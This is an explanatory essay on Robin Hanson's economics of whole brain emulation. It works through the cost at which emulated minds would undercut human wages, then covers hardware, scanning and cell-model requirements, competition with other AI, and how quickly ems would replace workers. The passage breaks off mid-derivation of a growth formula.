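# Robin Hanson's break-even condition: when brain emulations become cheaper than human workers

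## Brain emulations and the cost at which they undercut a human worker

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which engineers would scan a particular brain and use the scan to build a computer model that responds to inputs much as that brain would. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls a working emulation an "em". An em would be software with the memories, skills and habits of the scanned person. An employer could copy it onto any suitable machine and run it faster or slower than a human brain by paying for more or less hardware.

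Since the 1990s Hanson has argued that brain emulations (ems) would take over most work once running one costs less than paying a person, and that competition among copies would then push wages down toward the cost of the hardware. His argument depends on the break-even condition, the point at which the full cost of an em's work equals the human wage for the same work. The name is not Hanson's. His summary of *The Age of Em* (2016), the book that describes the scenario at length, states the condition more loosely, saying that ems displace humans in most jobs "when they can be made cheaply".

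Hanson's *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) lists three technologies needed to make a brain emulation, or em: powerful parallel computers; scanners that record a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail; and a model, for each type of brain cell, of how incoming signals change the cell's internal state and produce outgoing signals. Engineers would match each scanned cell to its model, connect the models as the cells were connected in the original brain, and run the result. If the scan and models are good enough, the em should answer questions and do jobs as the original person would.

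How ems reach the break-even point depends on whether computers, scans or cell models arrive last. If computers do, the scans and cell models will already be available, and ems will start work when falling hardware prices cross the threshold. If cell models do, the hardware may have been cheap enough for years, and the first em that works properly could undercut a human worker immediately. Hanson guessed in 2008 that the cell models would take longest.

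### How the argument developed

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, called ems "uploads" and compared making one to porting software: a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works. His main example is an upload who practises contract law and is asked to let someone copy her. The copy might start life in debt for the price of its own brain and body, and pay off the loan from its wages. She agrees if the wage left after repayments would support a life she thinks worth living. Hanson's argument needs only a few uploads who reason this way, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. They keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest that any of them will accept. The essay therefore already contains a threshold wage, made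 up of loan repayments and a minimum standard of living, but it has no equations and so no formula for the repayments.

The formula came with a growth model. Hanson announced the first version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on 30 September 1998, and a revised version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, followed in 2001. The model is a standard textbook one, except that total labor L is the sum of human labor H and the labor U of machines able to do human jobs. Ordinary computers are complements to human workers because they make the workers' jobs more valuable, while machine workers are substitutes because they do those jobs themselves. Human wages rise with output per person until machine workers become cheap enough for investors to start building them. After that, wages follow the price of computers.

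*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, illustrates the model by comparing tasks to a landscape, with the ones people do best on the high ground, and machines to a rising sea. As the sea rises, machines take over some human tasks and the remaining ones become more valuable, so wages go up or down depending on which effect is larger. With ems, the sea would reach the edge of a wide plateau, because an em's abilities on most tasks would be close to a human's.

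*The Age of Em* (2016, with a longer revised edition in 2018) instead assumes that ems are cheap and applies standard results, mostly from economics, to work out what kind of society follows. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In the 2012 talk he defended this as the case where economists predict best, and as a baseline for judging any intervention. He also assumes that nobody can merge two ems or extract part of one, such as the part that does music. In the book's labor chapter, in a passage that Econlib reprinted on release day, he describes competition among ems lowering pay until it almost matches "the full cost of the computer hardware" that an em runs on. In a later chapter, *Variations*, he names computing hardware as the main cost of em labor. Neither passage gives a price, so a reader who wants to know how cheap ems must be to undercut human workers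 has to go back to the growth model and to a list of costs that Hanson gave a journalist.

### The condition in words and symbols

Hanson described how em wages would be set in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from when he was writing the book. Once factories can turn out em computers quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job has to fall to the sum of three amounts: the cost of renting and powering a computer that can run an em brain, each trained copy's share of the cost of training an em for the job, and a premium big enough to bring a second capable em into the market.

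Hanson was describing where wages end up. Set against the human wage, the same sum gives the break-even condition. For one machine over one year:

w × h = R + E + T/N + C

Here w is the human hourly wage, and h is the number of human-equivalent hours of work the machine delivers in the year. R is the hardware rent, the yearly cost of using the machine, and E is the cost of energy, cooling, space and communication. T is the cost of training, spread over the years the training stays useful. N is the number of trained copies, and C is the premium that draws in a competitor. The em running cost is R plus E, divided by the hours the em works. Ems undercut people when the left side is larger than the right.

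For common jobs, the training term is close to zero because many copies share the cost. If it cost $300,000 a year to keep a lawyer trained, each of 10,000 copies would bear $30, and Hanson talks of a billion copies. For a job that employs only a few dozen people in the world, the training term could determine whether ems are cheaper than humans. The cost of developing ems, which the io9 list leaves out, also matters little when there are many copies. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson supposes that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. The omission is reasonable because development costs, once spent, don't affect the price of another copy, though they do affect whether anyone develops ems in the first place.

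The sum includes the premium because the owner of an em with no competitors has no reason to charge much less than a human worker earns. If people earn $30 an hour and the em's other costs come to $20, the owner can charge $29. Employers would still switch to the em, but the wage would barely change until a second supplier entered the market.

None of this requires ems to be property. In the growth paper, Hanson points out that investors can recover their money from machines they own or from autonomous machines that repay a debt. A free em could demand more than its running cost, as the contract lawyer does.

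### The rent on a machine that is losing value

R takes some care, because computers lose value quickly. Suppose an investor buys a machine at price P, rents it out for a short time dt, and sells it again. With a yearly interest rate I, the interest on the money comes to I × P × dt. Over the same time the price changes by P' × dt, where P' is the rate of change in dollars per year. When prices are falling P' is negative, and the investor loses −P' × dt on the resale. The rental income, R × dt, has to cover the interest and the loss, and competition among investors keeps it from covering more. Dividing through by dt gives

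R = I × P − P' = (I − P'/P)P

where P'/P is the yearly rate of change of the price as a fraction of the price. Hanson gets the same result by comparing income and resale value over a longer holding period. He assumes that machines do not wear out and that factories can supply them instantly. Wear at a yearly rate d would simply add d inside the bracket.

This becomes a rule about hiring because the same hardware has other uses. In the model, an ordinary computer brings in its marginal product, (I − P'/P)P. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, which sets the input's pay in a competitive market. While labor's marginal product is below (I − P'/P)P, a computer is worth more doing ordinary computing, and nobody builds machine workers. Investors begin to build them when labor's marginal product reaches that level. The model has no separate terms for energy,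 training or the premium, so its rule corresponds to the condition above with only R on the right side.

### A worked example

A person who earns $30 an hour for 2,000 hours makes $60,000 a year. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and computer prices halve every two years, the pace in the growth paper's numerical example. That pace is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year, so a year's rent on a machine is 5% plus 34.7%, or 39.7% of its price. An em that works the same 2,000 hours and has no other costs then breaks even with the person if its machine costs about $151,000. If computer prices are stable, the rent is only the 5% interest, and the break-even price is $1.2 million.

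The two figures differ because a buyer can wait for prices to fall. Suppose the machine never wears out and the $60,000 annual wage lasts forever. The wage would cover the interest on a $1.2 million machine, but if prices halve every two years, the buyer does better to wait. Waiting one year forgoes $60,000 of work but cuts the price by about $350,000 and saves a year's interest. Waiting remains worthwhile until the price falls to $151,000. At that price, the machine loses value at a rate of about $52,400 a year and the interest is about $7,600 a year, which together equal the $60,000 of work lost by waiting another year. The fall from $1.2 million to $151,000 takes about three halvings, so the buyer waits about six years.

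Other assumptions move the figure a good deal. Each row below changes only what it names.

| Assumption | Yearly rent as share of price | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: 5% interest, prices halve every two years, 2,000 paid hours | 40% | $151,000 |
| Stable prices | 5% | $1.2 million |
| Prices halve every four years | 22% | $269,000 |
| 20% interest | 55% | $110,000 |
| Machine also wears out at 10% a year | 50% | $121,000 |
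| 6,000 paid hours a year | 40% | $454,000 |
| Energy and cooling cost as much as the rent | 40% | $76,000 |
| 6,000 paid hours, and energy and cooling equal to the rent | 40% | $227,000 |

The 6,000 hours come from using short-lived copies, a practice Hanson expects to be common. An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies its hardware around the clock. If a copy instead starts fresh, works for eight hours and then ends, another copy can use the hardware, and the hardware cost per working hour drops to a third, as he told io9. In the book he calls such copies "spurs" and puts the saving at a factor of two or three. But whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends, so the higher figure suits routine tasks better than jobs where experience builds up.

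The energy assumption also comes from Hanson, who expects ems to spend about as much on renting hardware as on powering and cooling it. Training and the competitor premium lower the break-even price further. For an em economy with plenty of competing workers, he estimates that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If training and the premium accounted for that entire factor of four, the $227,000 in the last row would fall to $57,000. All these prices are for enough hardware to run one brain at human speed, however much computing that takes.

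### Why speed cancels out

On Hanson's assumptions, an em's speed makes no difference to the break-even condition. He takes the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, over a range from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. An em at a thousand times human speed therefore needs a thousand times the hardware, which costs $151 million in the base case, and does a thousand years of work in one year. Speed multiplies R, E and h by the same factor, so the cost per unit of work does not change.

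Cost could plausibly rise in proportion to speed if the emulation, like a brain, divides into many parts that run in parallel. But the extra work offsets the extra cost only if the employer has a use for the additional thinking. Hanson noted in 1994 that the first uploads would have mostly human co-workers and would manage physical processes tuned to human speed, so running much faster might not justify the cost of the hardware. An em could recover some of the loss by slowing down while it waits. Hanson expects the first ems to run near human speed anyway, so the base case applies to them.

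### Is an em's hour worth a human hour?

The simplest version of the growth model adds machine labor to human labor one for one, and the $151,000 figure makes the same assumption. This probably overestimates how well early ems could replace human workers. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expects early uploads to be at a disadvantage because they lack ordinary bodies. Crude eyes and fingers might be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics, but he thinks janitors would be safe from competition for longer than programmers. He also says people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, so an upload that can read the manuals quickly would still have most of the job to learn. A large group of copies of the same person may also think too much alike for creative work, although he thinks uniformity could help workers build a reputation in contract law.

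Later, the growth paper drops the one-for-one premise and gives humans a different advantage in each type of job. A person who does twice as much per hour as a machine keeps the job until the machine costs less than half the wage. In the example, an em half as productive as the human breaks even at $76,000, and one twice as productive at $303,000. Each kind of work therefore has its own break-even price, and machines first take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson counts an upload's wages per product rather than per hour, which is the right unit for this comparison.

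Later ems might well be better workers than the people they replace. Hanson said in 2012 that a firm scanning people for profit would look for the smartest and most conscientious workers it could find, and in the book he compares typical ems to Olympic gold medalists and heads of state. This seems right for a mature industry but less certain for its first years. In the book, the first scans destroy the brain, and the preferred candidates are people at the peak of their careers, who have the most to lose. In the 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients (people whose bodies were frozen after death in the hope of later revival), if permission to experiment on their brains were easier to get. Those patients would not necessarily be the best workers available.

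Once a firm has a scan of an outstanding worker, her copies need no more hardware than anyone else's. The labor chapter concludes that the most skilled ems can therefore be as plentiful as any other kind, so employers would hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do now. For the same reason, the break-even condition is met first for the highest-paid workers, at least for desk work. A lawyer who earns $600,000 a year breaks even with an em on a machine costing $1.5 million, ten times the figure for the $60,000 worker. If prices halve every two years, hardware reaches that price more than six years sooner.

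## Whether emulations will get cheap enough, and before other AI does

Ems can undercut human workers only if a machine that runs one brain at human speed becomes cheap while human-like labor is still scarce. The machine's cost depends mostly on how much of the brain's detail a working copy must include, which nobody knows. Whether labor is still scarce by then depends on progress in other kinds of AI.

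### How much detail a copy needs

In the 1994 essay, Hanson assumed, without estimating either number, that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. He used these numbers to illustrate how small an upload's body could be, and arrived at a body about 7 millimeters tall that moves 260 times as fast as a person and uses about 16 watts.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, worked out the demands more carefully. Its central idea is scale separation. A program that emulates an old computer copies how the bits change and ignores the electric currents in the chips, because the currents matter only through the bits. If the brain has a similar cut-off, an em can leave out everything below it; otherwise, emulation is infeasible.

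The roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail, and four of them matter most for cost. Level 3 averages the activity of groups of neurons. Level 4, the spiking network, tracks each neuron's firing and the state of each synapse (a connection between two neurons). Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and tracks the currents and voltages in each. Level 6 adds the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals per compartment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed by multiplying the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second. They get 10^15 operations per second for level 3, 10^18 for level 4, 10^22 for level 5 and 10^25 for level 6. Modeling proteins takes 10^26 or more, and modeling single molecules takes 10^43.

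Two of these products look wrong by a factor of ten. For level 4, the roadmap's inputs are 10^15 synapses, 10 operations each and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19. For level 5, the roadmap lists 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which makes the total 10^21. With both corrections, going from spiking to electrophysiology multiplies the computation required by 100 instead of 10,000. The figures below are the published ones.

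Most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. One participant, John Fiala, argued that capturing what is specific to an individual brain takes at least level 4. Hanson's 10^15 matches level 3, so it is probably too low for an em, which has to keep a particular lawyer's knowledge of contract law.

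Other estimates near 10^15 measure something different. The roboticist Hans Moravec got about 10^14 instructions a second by comparing the retina with image-processing programs and scaling up to the whole brain. That is roughly the computing power the brain's work would take if engineers understood it well enough to rewrite it efficiently. An em has the advantage that nobody needs to understand it, but the computer has to run all the parts. Some of the gap might close with experience. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to need finer detail than later ones, because the first builders won't know what they can leave out.

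### The price in late 2026

The rental price of a processor covers the hardware and usually its power, cooling and space, so it is a fair stand-in for the cost of running an em. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip for AI data centers, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An H100 can do about 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak.

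A level-4 em at 10^18 operations a second therefore needs 1,000 H100s, which rent for $2,740 an hour, or 91 times a $30 hourly wage. If prices halve every two years, the gap closes after six and a half halvings, or 13 years. At the advertised price, it takes 14 years. At 10^15 operations a second, one H100 is enough, and the em already costs less than a tenth of the wage.

This counts only arithmetic. The em's state also has to fit in memory, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The roadmap puts the memory for level 4 at 8,000 terabytes, which would fill 100,000 H100s. The table uses whichever requirement is larger.

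| Level of detail | H100s for arithmetic | H100s for memory | Cost per hour | Years until $30 an hour, if prices halve every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: groups of neurons | 1 | 625 | $1,700 | 12 |
| 4: spiking network | 1,000 | 100,000 | $274,000 | 26 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10 million | 125,000 | $27 million | 40 |
| 6: chemical concentrations | 10 billion | 12.5 million | $27 billion | 60 |

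Emulation at 10^15 is no longer cheap once memory is included. Storing even Hanson's 10^15 bits would take about 1,600 H100s, at a total of $4,300 an hour. These estimates are probably too high, since ordinary server memory is much cheaper than the fast memory on an H100. The roadmap also assumes 10^15 synapses, the top of the usual range. With 10^14, the bottom of the range, level 4 costs $27,400 an hour and breaks even in about 20 years. If the em rests for sixteen hours a day on its own hardware, breaking even takes about three years longer at any level.

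A more recent estimate is close to the level-4 figure. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) considered a moderately detailed model with five compartments per neuron and synapses that change strength over short periods. They concluded that emulating a human brain in this detail would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 H100s. At $2.74 an hour each, those H100s cost $274,000 an hour. The model leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so the em could not form new memories, which would rule it out for most jobs.

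Moving data is also a problem. The largest simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, by Lu and colleagues, had 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, with the wiring guessed from coarse brain scans. It used about 14,000 graphics processors and ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain, so an hour of simulated time took roughly a million processor-hours or more. Some of this work is avoidable, because simulations usually update every synapse about 10,000 times a second, while cortical neurons at rest fire only a few times a second. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude. But the machine would still have to store every synapse, so it would need nearly as much memory.

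### Whether prices still halve every two years

In the roadmap, processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, so prices halve every 1.1 to 1.9 years. A machine capable of 10^18 operations a second would have cost $1 million in 2019 on the faster trend, and would cost that in 2042 on the slower one. The faster trend has clearly not held. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, does slightly more than 10^18 operations a second (at higher precision than an em might need), and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a supercomputer.

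Rental prices in late 2026 don't show the expected decline either. The B200, a newer Nvidia chip with somewhat more than twice the H100's arithmetic and memory, rented for $9.52 an hour on November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is about three and a half times the H100's October price, so the newer chip was no cheaper per operation. The two figures come from different price measures and a few weeks of data, which is too little to establish a trend. But they fit Hanson's growth model, in which hardware rent depends on what computers can earn in other uses, so demand for AI makes ems more expensive.

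Memory and communication have also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. If em costs fall only as fast as bandwidth between chips grows, they halve every four years, and level 4 takes 54 years instead of 26.

The cost of hardware for a spiking em will probably fall to the level of an ordinary wage around the middle of the century, though it could take decades longer. A late date doesn't refute Hanson's argument, which sets no deadline, but it does give other AI a long time to arrive first.

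### Scans and cell models

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to combine hardware with the other two technologies, scanning and neuroscience. He generated 100,000 scenarios, randomly choosing for each a required level of detail (centered on electrophysiology), a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for computing prices that eventually flattens. Serious scanning research started at a random time in the following 30 years and took about a decade, while the time needed for the neuroscience varied much more widely. The first emulation arrived when all three technologies were ready.

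In the scenarios where Sandberg's model reached emulation, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware came last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of scenarios, computers never became good enough. But with an older set of computer prices, neuroscience came last most often, and 51% of scenarios never reached emulation. Sandberg said the model largely combined his own guesses, and it is more useful as a record of what an informed researcher thought in 2014 than as a forecast.

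His dates are also not break-even dates. He put the threshold for competing with people at roughly $1 million per em. When hardware is the last technology to arrive in his model, the first em costs between $1 million and $1 billion. At $1 billion, the price would have to halve every two years for another 20 years before ems could compete. When neuroscience or scanning arrives last, the first em may already cost far less than the threshold.

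Researchers mapped the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, they had complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, and had partly reconstructed a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, with about 120,000. The largest human sample scanned at this resolution is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain. Imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

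Correcting the computer's tracing of neurons is harder still. In the human sample, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron. The cost of reconstruction has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for larval zebrafish, but at that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For a mouse, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Proofreading is the part of the work that better AI is most likely to make cheap. Researchers are also labeling neurons with combinations of proteins so that software can recognize two separated pieces of the same cell. In one demonstration, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

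Cell models look like the harder problem, as Hanson guessed in 2008. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and in mice, light scatters too much to image single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimeters. So modelers of large brains will have to infer how each cell behaves from its structure and chemistry. One experiment on mouse cortex provides some evidence that they can, since the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. But the most advanced whole-animal model in 2026 is of a worm whose wiring diagram was published 40 years earlier, and the simulated worm moves realistically but cannot learn.

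Schons's optimistic guess is that a convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, if emulation of smaller brains succeeds first. He says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate, "likely a few decades away". Both dates are close to the hardware date for a spiking em, so it is hard to say which technology will come last.

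### If other AI comes first

In his 1994 essay, Hanson supposes that AI is hard, and that computers become as powerful as the brain well before programmers can match its abilities. Ems are valuable in that world because losing human workers would still cut output substantially. He wrote that owning human-level AIs would be more like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, which would leave hardly any point in working. In *The Age of Em*, he expected other AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive.

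This looks wrong as a forecast of ability. By late 2026, AI systems were proving research-level theorems and finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, while ems were still decades away. But Hanson prefers to measure progress by income, and people still earn far more for mental work than computers do. On that measure, AI may not be halfway yet, but it has decades to get there before ems arrive.

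Hanson replied to this objection after the book appeared. He accepts that software may take over many mental tasks before ems arrive, but expects ems to win a lot of them back. Today's software has an advantage because its hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same, and ems would remove that advantage by running on the same computers. Hanson thinks the brain's own software is unusually well integrated, while artificial software relies on separate modules that are quicker to build but decay sooner. He also expects neither kind of software to win everywhere, because mental work is so varied. Even if ems earned only 10% of world income, he says, his book would still describe much of their world.

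Hanson assumes that AI improves through many small advances. If one team found an insight that let it build a system better than people at almost everything, that system could displace ems as easily as humans. He considers this very unlikely, because advances in computer science have not usually been that large. Since then, several companies have advanced AI at a similar pace, which is compatible with his view. But general-purpose models have also become able to do many kinds of task at around the same time, which makes it less plausible that they will remain unable to do a large set of jobs for decades.

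A more serious problem with Hanson's reply is that an em needs far more computing than an AI, even if both run on the same kind of computer. A large AI model might occupy 8 to 16 H100s, compared with 100,000 for a level-4 em. To win back a task, the em has to be cheaper than the AI that does it, and falling hardware prices don't help, because they cut both costs by the same proportion. The em has to need less hardware, through better cell models or a simplified copy, or else do the work much better. Hanson's reply is strongest for tasks that AI does badly at any price, and nobody knows how many of those will be left in the 2040s.

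Advanced AI might also bring emulation forward by taking over the proofreading and designing better experiments, but it could not remove the laboratory work. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can test them, preparing a brain takes weeks, and a careful team would check a mouse emulation before destroying a human brain. Even with AI doing all the thinking, these steps probably take at least six months and quite possibly more than a year, and the AI would keep improving during that time. The main argument that emulation will come too late to matter economically is that an AI good enough to speed it up would already be doing the work that ems were supposed to do. This argument is weaker if AI progress stalls, or if governments halt it and leave emulation research alone.

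### The 80% estimate and the bet

Hanson wrote in the book that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held. The book also gave a figure without that condition, which he later quoted as at least 5%, though others quote it as 10%. After working through his reply, he was confident enough to put the unconditional chance at 80% and offer to bet at even odds.

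The bet is that within some number of doublings of the world economy after ems become "as cheap as the median human worker", there would be a period when more than some percentage of world income pays for em work. The book would be a useful guide during that period. The bet leaves both numbers blank. If ems never become as cheap as the median worker, nobody wins or loses, so the bet cannot test whether they will reach break-even. It does test what happens if other AI comes first, since AI could keep the ems' share of income below the agreed percentage.

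AI could also delay the start of the bet by lowering wages. If it pushed the median wage down from $30 to $3 an hour, ems would have to be ten times cheaper to meet the condition.

### Applying the condition to other AI

Much of the break-even condition also applies to AI that doesn't copy a brain. Hanson's growth model covers any machine that can do human jobs, and an AI worker has the same kinds of cost as an em. At $2.74 an hour per H100, running a model on eight of them costs about $22 an hour. That is less than a $30 hourly wage even if the model does only one person's work, and a single running model can usually serve many users at once.

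Human-equivalent hours are harder to apply to other AI. A good em of a lawyer can do whatever she could do at a desk, so an employer can use one hardware price to decide whether to switch. Another kind of AI may draft a contract in a minute but miss a clause that she would have caught. Employers have to work out its break-even point task by task, including the cost of checking. If a draft takes $1 of computing and half an hour of review by someone paid $30 an hour, it costs $16, and cheaper chips can save at most $1 of that.

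An em also starts with what the scanned person already knew, while an AI developer has to pay to train that knowledge into each new model. But developers can redesign an AI to need less computing, so its cost can fall even when hardware prices don't. An em's builders can do this only to the extent that they learn which details of the brain they can omit. An AI's cost also doesn't have to include the minimum standard of living that Hanson's contract lawyer required before she would agree to a copy.

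## How fast emulations would replace human workers

Computing prices halve every two years at best. Emulations could still replace most workers within a few years of the first job reaching break-even, because many other jobs may be close to break-even by then.

### Why a gradual fall in cost could have a sudden effect

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson described tasks as a landscape in which rising water represents machines taking over jobs. A small rise floods more jobs where the slope is gentle, meaning that the human advantage over machines changes little from one task to the next. The slope is steep for ordinary software, which is far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at gourmet cooking. If the human advantage over software varied by a factor of a million across the landscape, and costs halved every two years, software would replace people at the last task about 40 years after the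 first.

An em's skill relative to humans should be about the same in law as in accounting, so ems would become cheaper than human workers in different jobs at about the same time. If the human advantage over ems varied across jobs only by a factor of two, ems would go from being cheaper in the first job to being cheaper in all of them in two years.

How gradually machines take over jobs also affects what happens to displaced workers. When machines took over car assembly in the 1920s, saddle makers and stable hands lost income, but machinists and car designers gained because their work became more valuable. If machines become cheaper than humans at most jobs at about the same time, displaced workers will have few such jobs to move into. Hanson says humans might keep a few jobs, such as serving and entertaining rich people who want a human to do it, but he also considers the case in which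 machines take every job.

### How differences between jobs spread the change out

Even if ems were equally good at every job, they would become cheaper than the best-paid workers first, because pay differs between jobs while the hardware costs the same. If pay runs from $15,000 to $300,000 a year, the cost of an em must fall by a factor of twenty to go from matching the highest pay to matching the lowest. That is about 4.3 halvings, which would take about 8.6 years if costs halve every two years. Most of the change could be quicker. If most workers earn between $30,000 and $90,000, the cost of an em would fall through that range in a little over three years.

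Computer vision shows how break-even can differ by task. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) compares the cost of building and running a good enough vision system with the wages it would save. At the costs of that time, American businesses would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages they paid for vision work. Costs have fallen since, but the example shows that a technology can be capable of far more work than businesses use it for. This gap should be smaller for ems, since the same technology would work for every desk job and employers wouldn't need a new system for each task.

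In the version of Hanson's growth model where the human advantage differs from job to job, machines do every job where that advantage is below a threshold, and people do the rest. In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile job as at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows 22% a year. Machines then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in about four years.

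Two things slow the border down in this example. The human advantage triples, and people crowd into a third as many job types. The crowding cuts their wage, relative to output per person, to a third of what it was, so machines have to undercut a lower wage. Computers must therefore become nine times cheaper relative to output per person. This takes about four years, during which computer prices fall to a quarter and output per person grows 2.2-fold (4 × 2.2 ≈ 9).

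The 22% is an assumption, about halfway between the model's growth rates before and after the transition. The same equation gives these times under other assumptions:

| Rise in human advantage from the 25th to the 75th percentile job | Computer prices halve every | Yearly growth in output per person | Years for machines to go from 25% to 75% of job types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold (Hanson's example) | 2 years | 22% | 4 |
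| Threefold | 2 years | 2% | 6 |
| Threefold | 4 years | 2% | 11 |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 22% | 6 |
| Tenfold | 4 years | 2% | 18 |

Emulations could replace human workers quickly by historical standards without extraordinary economic growth, but this would take a lot of machines. In Hanson's example, the number of machines per human worker rises 27-fold in four years, doubling about every ten months. Factories in the model supply these machines instantly. If factories could double the stock only every two years, the same change would take nine and a half years, and machine rents would stay higher in the meantime.

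### Which technology arrives last

All of this assumes that ems at first cost more than human workers and then become cheaper. This is likely if computing is the last of the three technologies to be ready. Ems would already exist as expensive demonstrations, anyone could extrapolate the price of running one, and employers would replace their best-paid workers first. In his summary of the book's *Variations* chapter, Hanson calls this an "anticipated broad transition". He expects an anticipated but narrow transition if scanning comes last, and an unanticipated, narrow one if cell models come last.

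"Narrow" presumably means that only a few people are scanned at first. In the 1994 essay, Hanson argues that if scanning is expensive compared with copying, or if hardware is already so cheap that the earliest ems run very fast, the first few dozen ems could gain a lead in experience. Billions of their copies might then fill almost every kind of job. The amount of warning differs because investors can watch the price of a scan fall, but a brain model with one faulty cell type may not work at all, so outsiders could see little progress until the model suddenly works.

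*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the same issue for AI in general. Sandberg summarized the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford, leaving little to run more copies, and growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the limit, hardware will have improved beyond what the AI needs by the time it is developed, so developers can run many copies at once, or very fast ones. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang" and says it applies to brain emulations too, if neuroscience turns out to be the bottleneck.

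Suppose the cell models arrive ten years after hardware for one em fell to $30 an hour. If prices halved every two years, the first working em would cost 94 cents an hour. A job paying $15,000 a year pays about $7.50 an hour, so ems would be cheaper than workers across the whole pay range on the first day, instead of undercutting the highest-paid workers first and the lowest-paid 8.6 years later.

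Sandberg also concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity. This seems less true of ems. Hardware for a detailed brain model may not be cheap enough until mid-century or later, so an em transition could be both late and gradual.

Even if computing is the last technology to be ready, the change could still be abrupt. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to include more detail than they need. Once one works, its builders can remove details and check whether it still behaves normally. If this made emulations a hundred times cheaper over two years, their cost would fall from the top of the pay range to the bottom in about 16 months.

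### What would slow employers down

When ems already cost far less than human wages, the price of hardware no longer limits how fast they replace human workers. In his 1994 essay, Hanson says the em population would grow as fast as people can arrange loans, build brains and bodies, and learn new jobs, and as fast as the economy can absorb the new workers. Training mainly delays the first em in each profession, which has to learn much of the job from human colleagues at human speed.

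Firms would also have to reorganize. An office built around people who meet in person and go home at night would gain less from ems than one designed for ems, and managers would need time to learn which work they could safely give to ems. New firms staffed mostly by ems could avoid some of this, but they would still have to win customers and satisfy regulators.

Emulations would need robot bodies to do physical work. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated that once humanoid robots can do human physical labor, factories could be making a billion a year within five years, mostly by converting existing plants such as car factories. Four years of output at that rate would roughly match the world's workforce. He expects the price of a robot to fall from about $100,000 to under $10,000 and its operating cost to fall below $1 an hour. Todd bases his production estimate on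 the weight of material that factories process, so it is more informative about robot bodies than about the chips needed to run emulations.

Some human work may last much longer, because old technologies often survive beside better ones. In his Overcoming Bias post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson points out that people invented cities ten thousand years ago, but only about half the world's population lives in them.

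### How fast the economy would grow

Faster growth would speed up replacement, because a growing economy can build machines sooner. In the simplest version of Hanson's model, the steady growth rate of output is

growth = (technology growth + α × population growth + γ × computer price decline) / (1 − β − γ)

where α, β and γ measure how much output depends on human labor, other capital and computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. He assumes technology growth of 1% a year, population growth of 1.5%, and computer prices that halve every two years, a decline of 34.7% a year. Output then grows

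(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.3% a year

and doubles every 16 years. When machines can do human jobs, labor's 0.25 moves from α to γ:

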